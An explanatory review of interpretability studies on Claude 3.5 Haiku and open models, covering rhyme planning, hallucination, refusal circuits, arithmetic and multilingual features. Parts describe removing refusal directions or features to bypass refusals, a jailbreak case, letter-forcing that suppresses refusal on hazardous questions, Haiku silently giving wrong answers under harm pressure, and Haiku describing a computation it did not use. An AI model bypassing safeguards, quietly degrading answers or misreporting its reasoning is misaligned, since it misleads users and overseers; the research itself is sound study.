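The model wrote different lines to suit the new endings. In one line ending in "green", the rabbit evades the farmer, "so youthful and green". When the researchers instead fixed the line up to "starving" and injected "green" three times as strongly, the likeliest completions included "gremlin green" and "rat's green". The model could still reach "green", but only awkwardly, because the earlier words had been leading up to "rabbit".

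The table also shows that suppressing "rabbit" did not make "habit" more common, which doesn't fit the simplest account. Most of the gain went to "it", which repeats the last word of the first line, and "it" remained common even with both candidates suppressed. So the model has ways to finish a line that don't depend on the two planned words in the diagram. It also doesn't follow a single plan, since "rabbit" ended only 22% of the unaltered lines.

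To check that the effect was not limited to one poem, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, since one of the "rabbit" lines listed as successes ends in "a timid hare".

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% figure does not help to choose between these explanations, because an injection shows that the model can use an inserted plan but not how often it forms one itself.

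### What would count as planning

Much of the disagreement about this result is over what counts as "planning". A weak definition would require only that a future word be readable from the model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is far too easy to satisfy. For example, when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its next numbers are perfectly predictable, but it doesn't need to plan them.

They propose two conditions instead. The first, which they call forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept (the target) more than one token later. The second, which they call backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that allow the target to follow. If a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already has an Austin feature active, that feature may well cause the word "Austin"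 two tokens later. But this is not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" in between anyway.

Association would be a simpler explanation of the rabbit poem than planning. A line about a carrot that ends in "grab it" might activate words that rhyme and suit the subject, much as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. These words would stay active and make "rabbit" more likely at the end of the next line. Association would explain the features on the newline and the changes in the last word. It less easily explains the switch from "like a starving" to "a powerful", although an active rabbit feature could perhaps encourage phrases that fit "rabbit" without any target.

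In most of the 25 poems, the injected word "green" came at the end of the line, where the rhyme belongs, after words that led up to it. This position is better evidence against mere association, because an injection that just made the model more inclined to mention green things should produce "green" anywhere in the line, often near the start. The features therefore appear to act as a candidate for a particular place in the line.

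This supports planning in a fairly modest sense. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for a target word promote features for phrases that can lead to it, which is less elaborate than their description of a model that "reasons backwards" from its target. The graph gives no evidence that the model compares several complete lines and picks the best, but the planning claim doesn't require that, and for this poem it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The claim is much less secure as an account of how Claude usually writes verse. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that it rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot re-examine.

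### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen first tested a task easier than poetry, choosing between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". All five Qwen-3 models they traced were good at predicting "a", the more common article, but only the largest reliably predicted "an" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a".

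The graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an", partly through separate features for choosing an article. When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the models did worse on the "an" examples. When they multiplied these features by five on examples that a model had got wrong, the model did much better. This is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, though only one word ahead.

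The researchers used 985 first lines to study how the models complete couplets. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its circuit looked closer to improvisation than to planning. Near the end of the second line, features for "near end of line" made the model attend to the end of the first line, where it got the sound it needed to rhyme with. The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. This produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

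That shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the lines written under steering, removed the last word, and checked whether these lines made the new rhyme more likely than the original lines did. With the steering still on, the new rhyme was about equally likely after either. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did have features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models use these features to plan short phrases rather than whole lines.

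### A more optimistic result from 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the same dictionary-free method that Anthropic's team had tried on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took the difference between a model's average activity on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, then added it at a single token. In one example, Gemma2 9B originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

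Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning by deleting the last word of second lines that a model had written and having the model fill it in without seeing the first line. The model then has no reason to rhyme, so if it still tends to pick a word with the right sound, the rest of the second line must lead to it. All 23 models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme sound led to that sound about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues therefore call implicit planning universal, present even in models with a billion parameters.

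Some of the conflict arises because the two studies used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line helps while the steering continues, and Maar and colleagues tested what the line leads to on its own. The results are also easier to reconcile if planning happens late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads recovered between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets examined. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but they usually affect the output only towards the end of the second. The model may not have planned "light" when it wrote "Soaring", even though "Bathed in a golden" leads to that word.

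Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the newline, where it had worked in Claude, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The position matters because steering at the rhyme word could work even if the model is improvising, by changing the sound that the model later looks up. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) provides independent evidence that models can look up sounds this way. It identified an attention head in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that promotes information about pronunciation during rhyming tasks.

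### Information that is present but unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the difference between a model having information at the newline and using it. They trained probes to predict the eventual rhyme word from the activity at one token. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes predicted the rhyme word clearly better from the newline than from the first word of the next line.

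They then used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity at one token from a run on another text. Here the other text had a first line ending in a different rhyme, such as "fear" in place of "fright". If the newline holds a plan that the model uses, copying it should change the rhyme of the second line. The table gives the share of lines that took on the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once:

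| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. With single-layer patching, the rhyme word stopped mattering at around layer 30 of 62, just as the newline began to matter, and the effect peaked at 63%. Five attention heads that move information from the rhyme word to the newline accounted for about 90% of that peak. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

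Ma and Rui suggest that the newline in the other models may just accumulate information from the rhyme word that nothing later uses. A feature dictionary applied to such a model could well show rhyming words on the newline and lead to the same interpretation as in Claude. The interventions on Claude distinguish the two cases. However, suppressing a feature to −10 times its activity is a drastic change, and Ma and Rui have the same worry about their own result, since patched activity might have an influence that the model's own activity normally lacks.

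### Steering that reaches only the next word

The closest imitation of the Claude experiment had the most negative result. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used cross-layer transcoders on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, suppressing one rhyme and injecting another worked at only one position, as in Claude. But that position was at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, and intervening at the newline had no effect. Random features also had their largest effect at the end, though it was far weaker. A single effective position is therefore not in itself a sign of planning. The Claude result was interesting because its effective position came a whole line before the rhyme word.

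Jacopin then let the models write the entire last line while steering at the newline before it. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. It did not determine the rhyme at the end of the line. This is roughly what we would expect if injecting a word only primes the model to say it, and it is very different from Claude's lines ending in "green".

These features may have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin chose them by the words they promote, whereas the Anthropic team found its planning features by tracing back from a completed rhyme. So he ran a test without features on Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Copying the newline's entire activity from one poem to the other changed the rhyme of the fourth line in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying. The test could have detected a rate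 of about 1.4%. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not refuting it, which seems right for models this small.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might appear only in larger models because it is hard to learn. The model needs a separate way of working backwards for each kind of target, and it learns easier improvements first. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on a model to plan. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway, so the mistake does not affect the text that follows. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might change that, because nothing then corrects a badly planned line. None of this explains why Gemma-3-27B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, and Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the architecture or the training.

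## Hallucination and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Dallas question and the couplet concern how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces a particular word. Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study what makes the model decline a question when it doesn't know the answer or when an answer could do harm.

A language model hallucinates when it makes up an answer, and training on ordinary text encourages this. A sentence that starts "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" will almost always go on to name a sport, so a good predictor of text should name one even if Batkin never appeared in its training data. Given those words as plain text, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When the researchers asked Haiku, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a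 text predictor into an assistant, had discouraged the guess, and the researchers looked for the mechanism that prevents such guesses.

### Declining by default

The graph for the start of the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features for sports activate features that promote the name of a sport. In the other, which has the stronger effect, a group of features labelled "can't answer" promotes the apology. The "can't answer" features are also active in other conversations when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information to reply.

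Surprisingly, the "can't answer" features get some of their input directly from features that are active in conversations between a user and an assistant, whatever the topic. The "can't answer" features therefore seem to be on by default. They get further input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the words of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. The "unknown name" features also seem to come on whenever a name appears.

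If Haiku declines by default, something must turn that default off when it knows the answer. A second graph, for the same question about Michael Jordan, traces back from the "can't answer" features, which are weaker than for Batkin or inactive. The features for Jordan activate two other groups, "known entity" and "known answer", which inhibit the "can't answer" features. On this account, Haiku needs no special signal for ignorance, because it declines unless it recognises something.

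When the researchers activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is less clear because an odd word is not quite a refusal, although the prompt had asked for a one-word answer.

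Most of their other interventions agreed with the graphs, but two results did not fit well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer. Also, as in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, interventions had interesting effects only when the changes were much larger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

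### A paper that Karpathy did not write

Haiku also makes up answers when nobody interferes with it. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. This is a sensible guess for someone who knows only Karpathy's field, but that doesn't explain why Haiku guessed instead of declining, as it did when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

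On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan graph were active. When the researchers activated them, Haiku made up a paper for Batson too, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. On the Karpathy question, several of these features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them heavily, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

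Invented numbers can illustrate how a half-familiar name could cause the error. Suppose the default towards an apology has a strength of 3, the question's push towards an answer has a strength of 2, and the model gives the stronger response. For Batkin, nothing inhibits the default, so the model apologises. For Jordan, recognition reduces the default to 0, so the model answers. For Karpathy, weaker recognition reduces the default only to 1.5, which is still less than 2, so the model answers although it has no paper to name.

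This explanation suggests that the label "known answer" is too strong. Features with that label were active on a question whose answer Haiku did not know, so they seem to respond more to a familiar subject than to a fact the model can recall. Models often invent citations, and the Karpathy graph is a single example that doesn't show how many of those cases have the same cause.

### Entity features found without graphs

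Much of this was already known from a simpler method. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using an existing feature dictionary, they then looked for features that were active more often on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, for all four kinds of entity. One such feature is active on "12 Angry Men", and another on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

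Steering with these features changed whether the model answered. Adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and preventing the model from writing in that feature's direction made it decline far less often. Adding the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The features came from a dictionary for the base model, but they also affected the fine-tuned chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably reused a distinction the base model already made.

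They also found that certain heads in later layers, which collect facts about an entity from its name, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for a known name. Failing to recognise a name may therefore make the model less able to retrieve facts, as well as more likely to decline. Haiku's graphs could not have shown this, because they hold the attention weights fixed.

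The earlier study had thus found both kinds of feature, provided evidence that they influence behaviour, and tested them on many entities in three models. The graphs added an account of how the parts interact. They suggest that the conversation itself activates the tendency to decline, that recognising an entity inhibits this tendency, and that an error can occur naturally when the model recognises an entity but lacks knowledge about it. Lindsey and colleagues support this account with only a handful of prompts.

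### Strong steering and ordinary use

Both studies relied on large interventions. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the whole residual stream, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually high strengths. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether Ferrando's features still matter at the values they have in normal use.

They first repeated the published steering on Gemma 2 2B and got a similarly strong effect. Then, on 400 new questions about unknown entities, they set the unknown-entity feature to a chosen value at the entity's name only:

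| Change to the unknown-entity feature | Change in the share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| Published steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points (33% to 79%) |
| Value far above its natural range, at the name only | +12.0 points |
| Value near the top of its natural range, at the name only | +1.5 points |

The last effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Che and Li also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown entity to a matching question about a known one. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declines, an effect also too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

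The known-entity feature did no better. Gemma answers more accurately when a question uses a video game's usual name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it uses a rare abbreviation, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's entire activity at the usual name to the abbreviation raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the whole difference. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. So the helpful information was present at the name, but this feature carried almost none of it.

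Steering a feature to an extreme can therefore control a behaviour that the feature hardly affects in normal use. Che and Li studied single features in a small model, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku, so the result doesn't show that the Haiku account is wrong. But the account still needs evidence from feature values that occur in normal use. A better test would set the "known answer" features on the Batkin question to the values they have on the Jordan question, and check whether Haiku then names a sport.

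In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could perfectly separate questions about real and invented entities from the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B onward. But the directions that separate these questions worked poorly for changing the model's behaviour. Adding one of them made the model invent more answers, and another reduced inventions only from about 70% to 40%. The second direction was nearly perpendicular, at about 83°, to the direction that promotes a refusal.

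If Haiku detects an unfamiliar name and declines to answer in separate steps, activating the "unknown name" features need not produce a refusal, which fits one of the awkward results in the model. The perfect separation of invented names is less impressive because many of them, such as "Norlandia", look invented. However, the model also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by how the names look.

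### Whether answering or declining comes first

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about the default in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a study of ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the model's highest score for a token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that begins a reply like "I don't know". The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain about 98% of the time.

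The researchers then found which attention heads and MLP layers push the difference up or down by learning how far each one could be turned off. Only about 5% mattered in a typical model. Those that favour answering tended to come earlier than those that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. In this account, the model first moves towards answering and then corrects for it, whereas Haiku declines by default and answers only when recognition suppresses that default.

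The two accounts may describe different situations. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary facts. The people and places in such questions can be familiar to the model. If these models refused by default, as Haiku does, recognizing those names would already have switched the default off, and something else would have to make the model abstain. The models and methods also differ, so this remains a guess.

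The researchers also found that removing the parts of a model that favour answering made it abstain less overall, although the opposite was expected. The removal flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. They explain that these parts also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The labels for such parts, like "known answer" in Haiku, therefore describe only some of what the parts do.

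### From particular dangers to a harmful request

Haiku also declines requests that it could fulfil. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and it refused because mixing them creates a toxic gas. It will advertise either product alone, so to refuse, it has to connect the two with the danger of combining them.

Haiku's refusals usually start with "I", so the researchers traced the attribution graph back from that word. When they suppressed important groups of features in the graph, they could bypass the refusal, which is evidence that those features help cause it.

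To see whether the same structure exists beyond this prompt, Anthropic's researchers started from a general feature for harmful requests and followed the global weights, which hold for every prompt. Upstream, they found features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer systems. These are mostly active in ordinary text and don't depend on a request to an assistant. The general feature responds to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation with an assistant. Features for refusing are downstream of it.

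The researchers also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from the public benchmark SORRY-Bench and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and the global weights between them were strong. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the cleaning-products graph alone, but it doesn't show that every refusal follows the same steps.

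Lindsey and colleagues propose that the two kinds of feature come from different stages of training. During pretraining, the model learns a separate feature for each of the many dangers described in its training text. Fine-tuning then connects these to general features for harmful requests, which trigger a refusal. In support, they report that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

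That evidence is weaker than it looks, because dictionaries tend to miss whatever is rare in their training text. Examples of assistants refusing requests are rare there, so the base model could have refusal features that these dictionaries lack. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Connor Kissane and others, which found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen an existing mechanism more than it builds a new one, much as Ferrando and colleagues concluded about unknown entities.

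In a separate case study of a partly successful jailbreak, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for harmful requests became strongly active only after Haiku had begun its reply.

### One direction or several

A method requiring far fewer resources had already given researchers control over refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction per model in the same way Maar and colleagues did for rhymes, by taking the difference between the model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in a standard test, but they largely stopped refusing when this direction was removed from their activity. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests as well.

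Setting this simple direction to an ordinary value was enough to change the model's behaviour, which was not the case for Ferrando's features. When Che and Li set a refusal direction in Gemma to its average value on prompts the model refuses, the refusal rate rose by 29 points.

Later work showed that more than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by directly optimising their effect on refusal. They found cones, each containing every direction made by adding a few basic directions in positive proportions, and every direction in these cones controls refusal. They also found separate directions that control refusal without affecting each other. Lindsey and colleagues consider their results consistent with this, since the influential features in Haiku fall loosely into several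 groups.

Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions that lack necessary details and of tasks the model cannot do. The directions for these were clearly different, but adding any of them had almost the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. For example, one led it to remark that it was not human, and another led it to reply briefly that the request made no sense.

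A feature dictionary helped explain this by showing that the different kinds of refusal share a small core of features, while each also has more specialised ones. Removing the direction for safety refusals still left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% on the other kinds. This matters for Haiku, whose "can't answer" and "harmful request" features come from separate graphs, because the two behaviours only partly overlap in Joad's models.

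Others had also separated recognising harm from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. The graph of Haiku has the same two stages. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looks for the first stage with a simpler method. It calculates which changes in earlier activity would most affect the refusal direction, then picks the dictionary features that point in the same direction as those changes.

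Attribution graphs add little to a single direction for switching refusal on or off, but they are better at explaining a particular refusal. A direction shows that the model is inclined to refuse the bleach and ammonia request, and a graph can also show which danger the model connected with the request.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic examined refusal again in November 2025, in a preliminary study by Purvi Goel, Wes Gurnee, Rowan Wang and Joshua Batson. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Haiku still chose an option, but often the wrong one, an effect the researchers call harm pressure.

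Haiku's accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would give. If the model worked out the right answer and then deliberately gave the other, accuracy should fall towards zero. The researchers looked inside the model to find out what happens.

The harmful sentence usually did not change which option the model represented as correct. With the sentence present, a "correct answer" feature was less active overall, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.

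The error under harm pressure happens when the model selects an answer, not because a later layer reverses a correct selection. Certain attention heads normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward to the position where the model answers. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to the wrong option.

To find what misdirects the heads, the researchers had to explain the attention weights that ordinary attribution graphs take as given. How much a head attends from one position to an earlier one depends on a score, which compares a query from the first position with a key from the second. If features describe the activity at both positions, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

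$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, u_{ab}$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the activity of feature $a$ at the attending position, $f_b(j)$ is the activity of feature $b$ at the earlier position, and $u_{ab}$ measures how the head combines the two. A positive $u_{ab}$ increases the head's attention to position $j$, and a negative one decreases it.

On a normal question, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer combines positively with the "correct answer" feature, so the attention head attends to the right option. When the question involves harm, this still happens, but the combination of a feature labelled "refuse and redirect" with features that detect harm in the text works against it. In other conversations, the "refuse and redirect" feature is active when the assistant notices harm and offers something safer. In one answer-selection head, its combination with the harm features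 was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no direct effect on the "correct answer" feature.

Invented scores show how this can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the correct option gets +3 for being correct, and the harm it suggests subtracts 4:

| Situation | Score of the correct option | Score of the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
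| No harmful sentence | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful sentence | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| Harmful sentence, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful sentence, harm feature added to the wrong option | −1 | −4 |

The head attends most to the option with the higher score, so it picks the wrong one only in the second row. The last two rows correspond to real experiments. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only where it enters the queries of some middle-layer heads. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option restored accuracy to 81% by making the model represent that option as more harmful.

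In the invented example, removing the harm feature from the correct option should also restore the right answer, but in Haiku it did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that many features across several layers detect harm, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. They also found that parts of the model's activity that their features don't capture interact with "refuse and redirect".

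This is the most convincing intervention on refusal in Haiku, because changing one feature in a small set of heads repairs a specific error on nearly all the questions. The result also gives little reason to think that Haiku plans to mislead the user. Features that normally help it refuse interfere with finding the answer, so it gives the wrong letter. This is still bad for the user, because a wrong answer without warning is harder to notice than a refusal.

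The base model is unaffected by harm pressure and gets all 129 questions right, so later training must have changed something. The researchers don't know whether it created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They found signs of similar interactions when users list symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, and when users ask for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a real one.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found interference in the other direction when they tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The models refused many questions when they had to answer in their own words, but almost never when they had to choose a letter. In Llama, disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letters raised the probability of starting a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while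 disabling random heads had little effect. The effect was weaker in Qwen.

Choosing an answer can thus suppress refusal in Llama, and refusal features can disrupt the choice of an answer in Haiku. In both cases the model still gives a letter, so it can score well on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge but refuse the same questions in an ordinary conversation, or score badly despite having the knowledge.

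## Mechanisms that recur across many prompts

Most of the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku explain one prompt or a few similar ones, but the features for harmful requests were influential across 200 different prompts. A mechanism that Haiku uses in many unrelated texts would be more valuable, because working it out once would help researchers understand how Haiku processes all of them. Addition is a good place to look for such a mechanism, since researchers can check what each feature does on every small sum.

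### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. They also recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For sums of this kind, the resulting grid is a complete description of when the feature is active. Nobody can produce such a description for a Texas feature. Three types of feature matter most:

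| Type | Active when | Example in 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Add | One number meets a condition | A number ends in 9 |
| Lookup | Each number meets its own condition | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | The total meets a condition | The total ends in 5 |

In the graph, these features form parallel paths. One path handles the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9, together with the 6 from 36, activates a "6 + 9" lookup feature, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. Another path handles rough size. It runs from a feature for adding something near 57, through a lookup feature for "about 36 plus about 60", to a feature for totals near 92. A third path is even rougher. All three paths lead to features for totals ending in 95, which promote the answer.

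The rough path puts 36 + 59 at about 92, which is three too low. The answer is still correct because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, so the rough total only has to be right to within about five. Carrying is also unnecessary, because the rough total already includes the ten from 6 + 9.

The lookup features may look like a detour, since a feature for totals of 5 could in principle read the two numbers directly. But it couldn't work in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the result with a threshold, so its input for the sum $a + b$ has the form $p(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + c$, where $g$ and $h$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

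$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, and at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5.

A lookup feature avoids the problem because it responds to only one combination. Suppose its input is the sum of 1 if the first number ends in 6, 1 if the second ends in 9, and a constant of −1.5. This sum is positive only when both conditions hold. Together, such features amount to a memorised addition table for single digits. A later feature for totals ending in 5 can then take input from the features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and the other pairs of digits whose sum ends in 5.

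The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a last digit weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough features did the reverse. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The two paths seem to be separate, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one of them fails.

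Much of this fits earlier work by Yaniv Nikankin and others, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" carried out by neurons. The graph also shows how the heuristics connect.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the school method. Haiku learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, while its ability to do sums came from training that rewarded the right next token. Nothing in that process makes the explanation match the computation, so the mismatch doesn't mean that Haiku was hiding anything.

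### The same lookup feature in other texts

Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the texts that activate the "6 + 9" feature had nothing to do with arithmetic exercises. One was a table of astronomical observations. The earlier observation periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, the current one began at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict the end time, minute 45. Another was a table of business costs that rise by about $9,000 a month, where the figure after $26,880 is $35,820. The thousands go from 26 to 35, which again means adding 9 to a number ending in 6 to get a number ending in 5.

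The feature was also active in academic citations, just before the year of publication. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The journal started in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959, which does not appear in the text. In the graph for this citation, five features from the simple arithmetic graphs combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

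For the citation, the researchers also replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the model reuses the same addition table here. The evidence from the astronomical and business tables is weaker, because it shows only that the feature was active where adding 6 and 9 makes sense. None of these examples explains how Haiku recognises that a text calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

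A reusable part also has to work when its result isn't the final answer. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the attribution graph for this prompt, the "4 + 5" features still push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features that respond to the type of expression favour the second route. Lindsey and colleagues call this only suggestive of a general strategy.

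### Opposites in three languages

The multilingual study tested for reuse by keeping a prompt's meaning the same and changing its language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for "small" and for opposites lead to features for large size, while other features represent the language and help select the right word.

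The graphs for the three languages overlap considerably in the middle. Of the 27 features that the researchers placed in multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The overlap between languages therefore depends on whether one counts all active features or only those that matter for the answer.

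The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

| Part changed | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for opposites replaced with features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Features for small size replaced with features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Early features for one language replaced with those for another | The same meaning in the new language |

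The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a count of shared features, because the later layers had to use the English features and still produce a French or Chinese word. The experiment did have to raise the synonym features to unnatural levels. It used six times their activity on a real request for a synonym, and the answer switched at about four times in every language, so the three languages at least behave alike.

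These graphs don't show how the model turns "small" into "large", which is an important step. The features for opposites seem to do this by changing where attention heads attend, and the graphs take attention as given. The experiments do show that the operation can be swapped across languages.

To see whether sharing goes beyond such simple prompts, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If each version activates 60 features and 40 of those are active in both, the overlap is 40 out of 80, or 50%. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

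Overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was largest for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which don't share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues link this to the models' capabilities, which is plausible, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

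Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's representation is multilingual and that English is its default output. The multilingual features for large size act more strongly and directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, which depend more on separate features for saying a word in a given language. The features for an English quotation mark promote "large" mainly by suppressing other features that favour the French word and hold back the English one.

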